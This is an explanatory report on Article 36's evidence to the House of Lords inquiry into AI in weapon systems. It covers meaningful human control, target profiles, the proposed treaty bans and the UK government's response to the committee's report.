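# Article 36's evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on AI in weapon systems

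## Autonomous weapons and the British debate before the inquiry

Article 36 is a British non-profit organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause. In 2023 it gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, whose thirteen peers (members of the upper house of Parliament) spent most of that year examining how far Britain should let software determine when a weapon fires. Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at Article 36, wrote its submission in April, and Richard Moyes, its managing director, answered the peers' questions on 8 June. They argued that people must keep meaningful control over the use of force and that states need a new treaty to secure it. The British government already accepted a version of the first claim but rejected the call for a treaty.

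### How an autonomous weapon system works

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, uses sensors to determine where and when to apply force, without a person choosing the specific target. In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, Minor broke the process into three steps. Sensors gather information from the surroundings. The system then calculates whether that information matches a target profile, a stored pattern of sensor readings that represents the kind of thing the user wants to hit. If it matches, the system applies force.

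In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 8 June, Moyes gave the example of missile defence. A radar monitors an area of sky, and the system responds when a signature fits the programmed profile of an incoming missile. The human part of the attack is the earlier decision to switch the system on in that place with that profile loaded, and nobody picks out the particular missile.

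Most of the difficulty comes from the target profile, which Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, defined as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. Moyes pointed out that no weapon of this kind can work without one. But a computer can identify an air defence battery only by readings of heat, shape or radio emission that usually go with one, so things that nobody meant to hit can match as well. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who appeared beside Moyes, told the peers that some loitering munitions, which fly over an area until they find a target, home in on anti-aircraft radar, and that the radar might be on the roof of a hospital.

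An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. At the committee's first session, on 23 March 2023, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said that a mine would count as a very rudimentary autonomous weapon system (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). In a buried anti-personnel mine, the pressure plate is the sensor, the profile is any weight above a threshold, which both a soldier and a child match, and the force is the explosion. Whoever laid the mine does not know who will step on it or when, and Hinds saw that ignorance as the root of the legal and ethical problems with all such weapons. AI adds to the problem when engineers build a profile by machine learning, because the user may not know which features of an object will set the weapon off.

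Noam Lubell, a professor of law at the University of Essex who sat on the same panel, thought this way of dividing the subject emphasised the wrong thing. Lubell called a landmine "dumb autonomy" and said some radar-homing missiles in use since the 1980s would also fit many of the proposed definitions. Lubell worried more about AI at earlier stages of targeting, such as software that picks out an object which a person then orders an ordinary jet to bomb. A rule about autonomous weapon systems would not cover that software. Hinds accepted that such tools carry risks but treated them separately, because a person still chooses the target and attacks it. The two were largely describing different dangers. Article 36 shares the Red Cross's starting point, so its proposals leave most of the danger Lubell described to other rules.

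### International humanitarian law and the weapons review duty

Two principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones. Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm they expect it to do to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate. Lubell told the peers that software already helps to estimate civilian harm, but that weighing that harm against the military advantage remains a human task that no foreseeable machine could do.

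Both principles require a human to be responsible for the decision. Hinds explained that lawyers judge the reasoning as well as the result, so a commander who weighed the likely harm in good faith, on the information available, may have acted lawfully even if the attack goes badly. Autonomy complicates this legal judgement because it is hard to say exactly what a commander weighed if they knew only roughly what the weapon would strike and when.

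Lubell and Hinds already disagreed at the first session about whether that calls for new law. Lubell thought the existing rules were sufficient. They already prohibit using a weapon to attack soldiers if it cannot tell a wounded soldier from a sniper, so the fault lies in the technology. Lubell also argued that declaring the law inadequate would admit to a gap that others could exploit during the years it takes to write a treaty. Lubell expected a treaty to be as general as the old rules, so armed forces would still need detailed guidance. Hinds replied that states had argued for nearly ten years without agreeing what the existing rules require of these weapons, which was reason enough to write something specific. Lubell's point about generality is an objection to a vague treaty, but it has less force against one that bans a defined class, such as weapons that fire on people. Lubell granted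 that states could validly choose such a ban on ethical grounds.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out these weapons reviews itself, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) presents them as the public's assurance that British weapons are lawful. Because reviewers apply existing law, the reviews add no limits of their own and cannot settle what the law on autonomy should be.

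The organisation Article 36 took its name from that provision and has no official part in such reviews.

### Article 36 and "meaningful human control"

Moyes told the peers that he had worked in mine clearance and bomb disposal before turning to treaties and policy on a range of weapons. By 2023 he was coordinating Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Article 36 sat on the steering committees of the global campaign and its British branch.

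He was also a member of the Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, an informal body that advised a senior official and had no decision-making power. It had met three times by June 2022, and the ministry stated that the panel had played no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Its April 2013 paper, *Killer Robots*, made that ban part of a broader demand for a positive obligation in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. The organisation hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013. In a briefing, Article 36 (2015) told members of Parliament that meaningful control required more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

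The phrase "meaningful human control" became widely used, partly because it was loose. Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, credits Moyes with coining it and complains that Article 36 gave only a passing account of what it meant. Years earlier, researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, had noticed a related problem in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. Article 36 had specified control over individual attacks, but others were dropping those words, which left it unclear whether humans were meant to control the attack, the weapon or some of the weapon's functions.

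Wood's sharper criticism is that, on some readings, the phrase is a disguised ban on fully autonomous weapons, because it demands constant human supervision, which would make a weapon no longer fully autonomous. Wood thinks people can exercise control beforehand, by limiting where and how they deploy a system. This seems a fair criticism of the early papers, but it fits the 2023 evidence badly. By then Minor defined control through the user's understanding of the weapon and limits on the area and duration of its use, and Moyes was content with missile defence systems that already worked within such limits.

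### The talks in Geneva

States had discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members meet in Geneva. They set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2017 and adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022) recorded that the group had still not agreed even on a definition.

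The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that all the others want. Minor said that Russia had been the main obstacle in recent years and that other states with a stake in these weapons would also block a binding outcome. About 90 states had by then expressed support for negotiating a legally binding treaty or protocol, but under the CCW's rules their support could not override an objection. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 70 states delivered a joint statement in October 2022 calling for internationally agreed rules, including prohibitions. Britain and the United States signed it, although neither was asking for a treaty.

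### British policy up to 2022

Britain had always refused to build autonomous weapons, but it would not make that position binding. In 2013, in a statement that Article 36 published, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt told Parliament that the country had no plans to develop lethal autonomous robotics but would not formalise this as a national moratorium.

The government's position also depended heavily on its definition of "autonomous", a term it reserved for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do this. In 2018 an earlier Lords body, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, called the definition clearly out of step with the rest of the world and recommended that the government change it within eight months. Article 36 was delighted, and warned in *Lords AI committee* that Britain might adopt weapons that select and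 attack targets without acceptable human control and still have no autonomous weapons by its own definition. The government did not take up the recommendation. It later adopted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "automated", but still had no working definition of an autonomous weapon system when the 2023 inquiry began.

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* set out a fuller policy in June 2022. The ministry declined to rule out AI in weapons, but it insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. It also repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. A person could be involved by supervising the system live or by setting limits on it in advance. To justify the second option, the ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where a defensive system may have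 to detect the threat and open fire faster than any human could react.

The ministry preferred international norms and codes of conduct, with the CCW as the main place to discuss them. When ministers were asked in 2022 whether they would back a treaty, they said Britain did not support calls for further legally binding rules (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Ministry of Defence*).

In a statement published as Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, the British members of Stop Killer Robots welcomed the policy for drawing a line and for dropping the term "higher-level intent". But they objected that the new phrase "could mean almost anything". The ministry had not mentioned limits on how long or how widely a weapon may operate, or whether its users must understand the target profile, and had not said whether a machine may fire on people automatically. They also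 noted that Britain was among the states refusing to support a CCW mandate for a new protocol, so Russia was not the only obstacle in Geneva.

The two sides were closer on the principle than their tone suggests. Both accepted that a person can control a weapon through limits set beforehand, but the ministry had not disclosed its limits.

### The committee

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed the inquiry, one of 20 ideas that peers put forward for special committees in 2023. The Liaison Committee, which allots such inquiries, chose four, including his. On 31 January 2023 the House appointed thirteen members "to consider the use of artificial intelligence in weapon systems, and to make recommendations" (Parallel Parliament, 2023), and told them to report by 30 November.

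Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who belongs to no party, chaired the committee. Its members included Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff who declared paid or advisory interests in several defence and security firms that use AI, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms control organisation. The Bishop of Coventry and Clement-Jones were also members. Lords Mitchell, Sarfraz and Triesman had joined by the time Moyes appeared in June.

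Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) described the panel as drawn entirely from the UK's political and military establishment, and judged that some members struggled with the technical concepts. Drone Wars UK is a member of Stop Killer Robots and wanted a tougher inquiry than it expected to get. Its description of the panel is still broadly right, though Browne's declared interests were almost all in disarmament.

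The committee published its call for evidence on 6 March, inviting answers from experts and non-experts alike by 10 April. It put six questions:

- What is an autonomous weapon system, and should Britain adopt a working definition?
- What are the risks, benefits and ethical concerns, and how would such weapons change armed forces and combat?
- What safeguards would make them safe, reliable and accountable?
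- Is existing international humanitarian law sufficient?
- Are the government's defence AI strategy and its 2022 policy statement an adequate guide?
- Do existing rules on AI and weapons suffice, and if not, what reforms are needed and what stands in their way?

Nearly 70 written submissions came in, and the committee heard 35 witnesses in person.

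## The case Article 36 put to the committee, April to June 2023

Minor and Moyes based their case on the fact that international humanitarian law places its duties on people. Minor wrote in April that weapons are tools, and that people must apply the law however sophisticated those tools become. Giving evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June, Moyes concluded that, in practice, nobody can judge whether an attack is proportionate, or answer for its results, without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit.

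### What control requires

Article 36 set out two conditions for meaningful human control. The user must understand what will trigger the weapon, including things that match the target profile by accident. The user must also be able to limit where and for how long the weapon operates. Minor pointed out that existing law gives no guidance on how large or how long a single attack may be. That hardly matters when a person aims each shot, but with an autonomous weapon system, one decision can cover many square kilometres and many hours.

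An invented example shows how fast the risk grows. Suppose that civilian objects matching a weapon's target profile appear at a rate of 0.2 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of encounters is the rate times the area times the duration:

- 1 km² for ten minutes: 0.2 × 1 × 1/6 ≈ 0.03
- 100 km² for six hours: 0.2 × 100 × 6 = 120

The first commander runs about a one-in-thirty risk of a civilian match and could inspect the area beforehand. The second can be almost certain that the weapon will repeatedly encounter civilian matches, but does not know which ones or where. (A single munition explodes only once, so the 120 is the number of chances for a mistake, not the number of deaths.) Limits are also of little use to a commander who does not know what else the target profile matches in that particular place, because the figure of 0.2 depends on this and the commander cannot calculate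 the risk without it.

AI matters to this argument only where it makes a weapon's effects harder to predict. Lord Clement-Jones told Moyes that earlier witnesses had called AI "simply applied statistics" and asked what the worry was. Moyes was worried about target profiles whose effects users could not foresee, and did not object to AI in weapons generally.

Article 36 made a separate argument against weapons that automatically target people, which does not depend on whether the user can predict the result. Minor called such targeting "digital dehumanisation" because the system treats a human being as an object that matches a pattern, which may encode race or gender. Minor added that existing humanitarian law does not address this, whereas European data protection law had begun to protect civilians from automated decisions with far milder consequences. A gun that covered a small strip of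 ground for ten minutes might satisfy both conditions of control, but Article 36 would still want to ban it if it fired on people automatically.

### The proposed treaty

Minor therefore asked for a legally binding instrument with two bans. The first would cover systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control, for example because they cannot adequately understand or limit them. The second would cover anti-personnel systems, meaning any that a person triggers by being present, coming near or making contact. For all other systems, the treaty would impose positive obligations requiring users to keep control of them.

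Lord Grocott wanted to know which actual piece of equipment this would outlaw. Moyes gave four examples:

- **Missile defence** is acceptable, because its users control it effectively.
- **The HAROP**, a loitering munition, is borderline. It can search an area for a long time, and its user's ability to predict the outcome weakens as the area, the duration and the complexity of the target profile grow.
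- **Sentry guns on the Korean border** could already target people autonomously, though nobody was using them in that mode. Moyes would ban that use.
- **A system that keeps learning its target profile after activation** falls under the ban on uncontrollable weapons, since its operator cannot know what it will come to treat as a target.

Moyes was not sure that any existing weapon clearly belonged in the last category, so the first ban is mostly preventive. Few people would object to it. At the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's session of 30 March, Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had said that a weapon of this kind would need a new legal review to check how learning had changed it, and that commanders would not want one. The harder disputes would be over weapons like the HAROP, for which the treaty would have to set limits on area and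 time. Neither Minor nor Moyes offered a figure.

### Questions for the government

The submission also contained two lists of questions, which Moyes had first published in 2019 and which Article 36 had already put to the government. Minor thought that "context-appropriate human involvement" ought to mean much the same as meaningful human control, and the answers would show whether it did. The first list asked whether Britain would accept:

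- systems designed to identify people as targets from biometric data
- systems that pick out groups of people by perceived race, gender or age
- systems whose idea of a target can change after activation without a person certifying the change
- users who know what a system is meant to hit but not which physical signature will set it off, as can happen with machine learning
- users who do not know what else the system might hit

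The second list contained seven statements for the government to judge as reasonable or not. According to these, users should take full responsibility for checking the risk to civilians. They should control the area and duration of the search so that they can meet their legal duties, and make their legal judgement close enough in time to the strike for it to still be relevant. They should set the number of times a system may apply force in one attack and understand what kind of force it applies. They should not use a system that will hit both civilian and military objects where the two are mixed.

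A government could agree to nearly all of the second list without supporting a treaty, since much of it describes careful military practice. The first list is more awkward for a government, because it would have to answer yes or no to the first two questions, which are about machines that select people.

### The peers' challenges

Lord Hamilton asked whether Moyes would still ban the Korean guns if North Korea built identical ones. Moyes said he would. He accepted that there was a military case for such guns but compared it to the case for anti-personnel landmines, and he warned that automatic killing zones would make civilians responsible for keeping out. He said armed forces had long been able to build these systems and had chosen not to use them in this way, so it would be easier to set the limit now than to pull back later. The ban would still carry the disadvantage Hamilton had in mind,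 but a smaller one than his question implied, because it would apply to the autonomous mode and a soldier could still fire the gun.

Lord Sarfraz asked whether it would not be an improvement if AI made a landmine safer. Moyes replied that the states that negotiated the mine ban treaty had heard arguments for adding technology to mines and had rejected them. He then addressed the idea that AI could tell fighters from civilians, saying that whether someone is a lawful target depends on the circumstances and that even carrying a gun does not settle it. A system that relied on physical characteristics could treat skin colour, age or gender as a sign that someone was a combatant. As a warning, he cited the American drone programme, in which he said officials might count men of roughly fighting age killed near a strike as military casualties.

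This is a good argument against any target profile built on appearance, but it does not quite prove that no machine could ever judge a person's status, because human soldiers also have to infer it from what they can see. To justify the ban however good sensors become, Article 36 has to rely on the claim about dignity, which Boulanin had told the committee was "highly contested" among those who discuss policy.

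Lord Browne raised the duty to review weapons. By his count, only eight of 174 states appeared to carry out the reviews, and Britain, one of the eight, published nothing about its reviews. Moyes supported the reviews but thought they fell short, because the existing law that reviewers apply does not specify how well a user must understand a weapon or how tightly the user must confine it. Secrecy made this worse, because states could not develop shared standards from reviews that nobody else saw. Britain might be applying good tests, he said, but outsiders had no way to know.

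The Bishop of Coventry asked whether existing law might be enough if states added a layer of interpretation. Moyes began, "I would say yes," then added that the law needed "additional legal augmentation". He explained that one could read the rules on use as simply enabling what the law already requires. A commander who must judge an attack has to understand the weapon and confine it, though the treaties do not put it in those terms. But Moyes called the anti-personnel ban precautionary and based on what society wants to prevent, so nobody could present it as interpretation.

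That was a substantial concession. On the rules of use, it left Article 36 and the ministry divided mainly over whether to make them internationally binding, and Moyes said he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials". Lubell and Yasmin Afina of Chatham House, an international affairs institute, objected that calling the law inadequate would imply gaps for others to exploit. The concession weakens that objection, because a treaty that spelled out what existing duties already require would not have to imply any gaps.

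Sarfraz also asked about domestic regulation, and how Britain could avoid regulating itself "out of business". Moyes answered only the first part, saying it was hard to legislate nationally without knowing where international law would settle. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who gave evidence beside him, answered the second, saying companies could innovate freely within a broad framework. When Lord Triesman asked about future-proofing, Moyes said he wanted rules about what a user must understand and control, with no mention of particular kinds of AI, so that a new technique would not make the treaty out of date.

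### Is the concept too vague, or a ban in disguise?

Two weeks after Moyes appeared, Tsvetelina Van Benthem, a doctoral researcher in international law at Oxford, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that she doubted people meant the same thing by "meaningful human control". One person might be satisfied if engineers set the parameters and the armed forces trained the users, while another might require a human decision before every use of force. She preferred to work from the specific duties in humanitarian law. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on military command and control, also argues that rival standards have spread because "meaningful" is imprecise.

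The complaint is fair about the phrase but applies less to the submission, because Minor's two conditions and twelve questions are more specific than most of what circulated under that name. They still rely on words such as "sufficient", but humanitarian law uses similar terms and has long required commanders to avoid "excessive" harm without a numerical limit.

Wood called some versions of the concept a disguised ban, but gives an example close to what Article 36 asked for. The example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. Wood says its users can still control it by keeping it away from farmland and building sites, or by sending it out at night, when the farmers have gone home. This is almost the same as Minor's rule against using such systems where civilian and military objects mix. Wood also doubts that anyone should deploy weapons that keep learning in the field.

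*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) contains the more practical objection that it seems paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them so that humans stay in control. Missile defence is a good counterexample, since limiting it to one patch of sky sacrifices little and doesn't slow it down. But the paradox is real for loitering munitions. Boulanin explained that the Harpy, an Israeli weapon similar to the HAROP, hunts mobile radars that switch on briefly in places the attacker does not know. A tight limit on area and time would remove much of the reason for having it.

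The Harpy also troubles Article 36 from the other side. Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, a written submission of March 2023, noted that the weapon cannot exceed a set time or leave a set area, and yet denied that it was under meaningful human control. If people unexpectedly come close to the radar, it apparently has no means of sparing them. Enemark, a professor of international relations at Southampton, looked for five signs of control:

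- humans control the selection of targets and the firing
- they can intervene in time
- they do not trust the AI too much
- someone can fairly take the blame for wrongdoing
- the designers have built human control into the system

Limits on area and duration reduce the danger Enemark described but cannot remove it. Article 36 would have to answer that the limits must be tight enough for the user's judgement to hold until impact, which may mean not using some weapons in some places. Boulanin suggested, for example, letting a munition loiter for ten minutes instead of three hours. He also reported that newer versions of these weapons let an operator abort the mission, so armed forces evidently see some value in being able to do so.

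### Witnesses who saw gains in autonomy

Other witnesses thought the committee should worry more about the disadvantages of keeping humans in charge. Boulanin listed five advantages that military planners claim for autonomous weapons: speed, reach into places where communications fail, persistence, precision, and the coordination of large numbers. At the committee's session on 20 April, James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe added that humans get tired, angry and traumatised, and sometimes commit war crimes.

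Keith Dear, a former intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu, went furthest. He wanted the armed forces to measure how often people make targeting errors in given scenarios, then test machines on the same ones. If the machines hit fewer wrong targets and missed fewer right ones, he argued, it would be unethical not to delegate to them. He suggested that a grieving parent might one day sue the ministry for leaving the decision to a human. Dear wanted existing law applied more strictly and saw no need for new law.

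Nobody had the data to settle this. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had told the committee on 30 March that the promised gains in accuracy had not been demonstrated, and that it was unclear whether anyone had a proven way to test weapons that adapt to their surroundings. Enemark objected that comparing machines with soldiers makes human failure the benchmark, so worse conduct by soldiers would make worse machines acceptable. Enemark also argued that fewer mistakes per attack might not help if faster weapons caused more wars or made them escalate, a fear Minor shared.

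Much of Dear's case is compatible with Article 36's rules on use. Dear wants commanders to check a system's training data and understand its parameters before giving it authority, which is a large part of what Minor meant by understanding the weapon. Both think a low average error rate is not enough, because a commander needs to know how the system will perform at the specific place and time of use. Their main disagreement is over weapons that target people. Article 36 would ban these weapons even if they proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians, whereas Dear would think it wrong to withhold them in that case.

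Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, called meaningful human control the "last trench-line" in a long retreat. He said technology had forced people to go from insisting on a human who approves each strike, to one who supervises, to something looser. He thought the phrase was about a year and a half old, though Article 36 had been using it for ten years. But he had a point that demands had loosened, since Article 36 itself had moved from demanding control over individual attacks to accepting missile defence.

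### Where to negotiate

Minor expected no binding outcome from the CCW because of its consensus rule, and wanted Britain to work through the UN General Assembly as well, which includes every state and had produced weapons treaties before. Minor thought a treaty would give other states a reference point even if some of the major military powers stayed away, and that without one, the states that used these weapons would set the standard through their conduct. Minor described the British position as a "holding pattern" and recalled that earlier governments had opposed new weapons treaties until other countries started negotiating them.

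Van Benthem doubted that a treaty would much influence states that were investing heavily in the technology. General Sir Chris Deverell, a former head of Joint Forces Command, did not see why states would sign a treaty elsewhere if they refused to sign one in Geneva. He also accused some witnesses of contradicting themselves by claiming that these weapons could never comply with humanitarian law and then asking for more such law. That criticism does not apply to Article 36, which thought many of the weapons could comply and wanted rules to make sure they did.

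Payne's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. AI development leaves few outward signs for inspectors to find, and states have a strong incentive to cheat. He said it is very hard to tell from outside what a weapon's code permits. This matters for the Korean guns, where a software setting could be the difference between a legal weapon and a banned one. Neither Minor nor Moyes explained how anyone would check.

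Moyes's short-term request of Britain was modest. He expected a General Assembly resolution in October that would probably ask the UN Secretary-General to consult states, without prescribing an outcome. Austria was leading the group of countries behind it, according to Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, a statement issued before the minister gave evidence in September. Moyes thought Britain could easily support such a text and called it a test of British leadership. When Baroness Hodgson asked each witness for one recommendation to the government, he recommended joining that resolution.

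Moyes told the peers that he expected an international legal instrument "within the next three, four or five years", or between mid-2026 and mid-2028. He said this would happen whether or not Britain worked on it, but sooner if it did.

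## The committee's report and the government's response, September 2023 to July 2024

The committee questioned a minister only once, on 7 September 2023, when James Cartlidge, the Minister for Defence Procurement, gave evidence. He appeared with Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, and Paul Lincoln, the Ministry of Defence's second permanent secretary, who chaired its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. In a statement before the session, Article 36 complained that the draft questions focused on narrow matters such as training data. It urged the committee to ask whether Britain would vote for and co-sponsor the General Assembly resolution that Moyes had recommended in June.

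### The minister's evidence

Lord Browne's question followed Article 36's statement closely, in places almost word for word, though he named no source. He said that the CCW talks had stalled and that the UN Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. He asked what Britain was planning in the General Assembly and whether it was working with other states there. In his reply to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, Cartlidge did not mention the resolution. He said the CCW had been an effective forum, that international law depends on building consensus, and that Russia was bound to cause difficulties. He did not even say that the government was still making up its mind, an answer Article 36 had said beforehand would not be good enough.

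Cartlidge was more forthcoming about human control, using the example of Phalanx, a Royal Navy gun that engages targets automatically once it is on. A commanding officer has to judge that the threat justifies switching it on, and its programmers have set strict limits on what it may engage. Cartlidge thought this was enough human involvement to make the gun lawful and to keep it from being "fully autonomous". He described a fully autonomous gun as one that could choose to switch itself on.

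Lord Fairfax tested this with an imaginary attack by 100,000 small drones, in which a person releases a defensive swarm whose drones then choose how to fight without human input. Cartlidge called the case hypothetical but thought it arguably acceptable if the programmers had set tight limits. If "fully autonomous" is used this way, Britain's promise never to have such weapons rules out very little, since a person switches on or releases almost any weapon an armed force would want to buy. What is allowed then depends mainly on the limits, and neither Cartlidge nor Lincoln said what they were.

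Cartlidge said that an autonomous weapon was not necessarily hard to define but that a rigid definition could have unintended consequences. When Lord Clement-Jones said he thought NATO had a definition of "autonomous", Cartlidge answered "Pass" and doubted that there was one, although his own department had adopted NATO's definition. Near the end of the session he said that he now had the definition and would write to the committee. Lincoln said a definition was not a bad thing in principle, and that part of the debate was "to what purpose people want to put the definition".

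Lord Hamilton asked whether autonomous weapons needed extra regulation. Cartlidge said that international humanitarian law was the best way to regulate them, because states understood it and agreed on it, and because its principles govern conduct in war whatever the weapon. Lord Houghton, by contrast, feared that legal, ethical and technical caution would deny Britain the advantages of AI while its opponents ignored the rules, and he asked whether the committee should recommend some leeway. Cartlidge declined to suggest recommendations but agreed that Britain must not restrain itself more than the law required.

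### The report and the reply

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023, with 36 numbered conclusions and recommendations. Its summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), accepted the government's aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" but found that "aspiration has not lived up to reality". Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) called the conclusions "hardly radical" but granted that several recommendations were useful.

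The government published its response on 21 February 2024, according to *Building a smarter smartbomb* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024). *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (Ministry of Defence, 2024) reprints all 36 points and replies to them in groups. It welcomes the report and says the report's title matches the government's own approach, but it rejects the recommendation on definitions outright and avoids committing on several others.

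### Definition

Minor had asked the government to build its policy around a broad idea of an autonomous weapon system. The committee wanted the government to adopt two definitions "without further delay". A "fully" autonomous system could, once activated, identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous system would have some decision-making autonomy in critical functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement.

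The wording for "fully" autonomous systems came almost unchanged from a paper Britain co-sponsored in Geneva in March 2023 with the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Minor had quoted the same wording in April and accepted most of it, but thought "lethal" unhelpful because death is a possible result of using any weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The committee kept the word. It also referred to the Geneva paper in a separate recommendation, so it did not need Article 36 to find the definition.

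Phalanx shows why the word "lethal" matters. Once a sailor switches it on, the gun selects and fires at targets unaided, which would seem to make it fully autonomous under the committee's definition. Britain could avoid that conclusion only by arguing that shooting down a missile is not "lethal force". Without the word "lethal", it would have had to stop saying that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons, or explain what else it meant by them. The definition of "partially" autonomous systems is broad in a different way, because it could cover software that merely identifies a target for a person to attack, which Lubell had worried about and Article 36 had left out.

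The Ministry of Defence refused to adopt any official definition "at this time" and gave its reasons at some length:

- Existing law already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee.
- Campaigners and others tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. The ministry called this "a threat to UK Defence interests", at the worst possible time given Russia's war in Ukraine.
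- The proposed definitions describe what a system could do and ignore the controls on it. A ban built on them might catch a weapon that its users had prevented from ever acting autonomously.
- Adversaries would use legal instruments to hold back legitimate British research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves.

The ministry did not accuse the committee of wanting a ban. It was right about how others would use a definition, since Minor had written that the Geneva wording broadly covered the weapons a treaty should regulate. But Article 36 wanted to ban only some of those weapons and allow the rest under rules. The argument about what a system *could* do also does not account for the Korean sentry guns, where Moyes objected only to the autonomous mode. Payne's doubts about verification strengthen the argument, because negotiators who cannot check which mode a weapon is in may be tempted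 to ban the capability itself.

The refusal also made things harder for Parliament. A member of the committee complained in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) that peers had to make "a series of inferential leaps" about what the government thought.

### Human control

Article 36 had asked for informed users, limits on area and duration, and answers to its twelve questions.

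The committee found human control hard to define. It listed factors that affect whether control is sufficient, including the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the system is used. These overlap considerably with Minor's conditions, but the committee treated them as considerations to weigh and set no minimum. It recommended that the government embed human control at every stage from design to deployment, particularly in selecting and attacking targets. It also wanted a commitment to build "meaningful human control" into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys, so that it would be clear who was accountable for its use.

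The Ministry of Defence said it was committed to meaningful human control and would achieve it "through context-appropriate human involvement". This was Article 36's term, and the ministry also went some way towards the substance of its position. In language Minor might have used, it promised that commanders and operators would understand the capabilities and limitations of their systems, and that there would be effective controls or limits so that they could meet their legal and ethical duties.

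Article 36 and the ministry still differed over who exercises control. Article 36 placed it with the person using the weapon in a particular place, who must know enough to judge the attack. The ministry spread it across the system's whole life and many people, including some who never go near the battlefield. Its controls include policy, testing and training before use; the targeting process and the parameters set for the system during use; and reports and investigations afterwards. An investigation may prevent later mistakes, but it cannot control the attack that prompted it, and a careful designer cannot replace a commander who knows what is in the area that day.

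The ministry said that the right degree of autonomy depends on the setting, and that more might be justified in a battle at sea or in high-speed air defence than in a crowded city. Moyes had defended missile defence systems on similar grounds. But the ministry did not directly answer any of the twelve questions, including the one about weapons that pick out people by biometric data.

The committee did not press for an answer on banning anti-personnel systems, and it did not propose such a ban in any of its 36 points. The ban was half of the prohibition Article 36 had asked for, and the half that existing law could not provide.

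### Weapons reviews

Moyes had called weapons reviews important but insufficient, and had objected to their secrecy. In September Browne asked whether a system could pass a review if even its builders did not understand its inner workings. Lincoln told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that people had to understand how a weapon operates and that it had to prove reliable, but he did not answer yes or no. Browne also asked when Britain would resume publishing review outcomes, as he said it once had. Cartlidge replied that publication was subject to national security.

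Weapons that keep learning were a particular difficulty. Lincoln said that a weapon that taught itself to do something substantially different would have to be reviewed again. Copinger-Symes added that the ministry was looking at ways to check such systems in the field but was "probably not there yet". Nobody explained how a commander would notice that the change had become substantial.

The committee addressed this gap by telling the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, especially those that continue to learn after deployment, and to set thresholds for triggering a new review. Moyes wanted a ban, but the committee was prepared to allow such weapons in service if they were reviewed often enough.

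The Ministry of Defence replied that reviews were already iterative, that a material change to a weapon would make a new review appropriate, and that its processes would have to adapt to learning systems. It set no thresholds. It said it would "continue to make every effort" to be transparent about governance, and pointed to the evidence and private briefings it had given the inquiry. It did not offer to publish any reviews, which left unresolved Moyes's complaint that states could not learn from one another's practice.

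### An international instrument

Article 36 wanted Britain to pursue a binding treaty through the General Assembly. The committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons and wanted the British government to help lead the effort. It said that states needed to agree on what makes a system compliant with international humanitarian law, that humans must keep their moral agency, and that non-compliant systems should be prohibited.

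This fell short of what Article 36 had asked for in two ways. First, the committee did not say that the instrument should be binding. In UK Parliament's summary, it noted that the outcome could be a treaty or non-binding measures clarifying existing law, that each approach had its advocates, and that the priority was to move faster. Second, it tied the prohibition to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully. An agreed list of criteria would still have been useful, but it would not have produced the anti-personnel ban.

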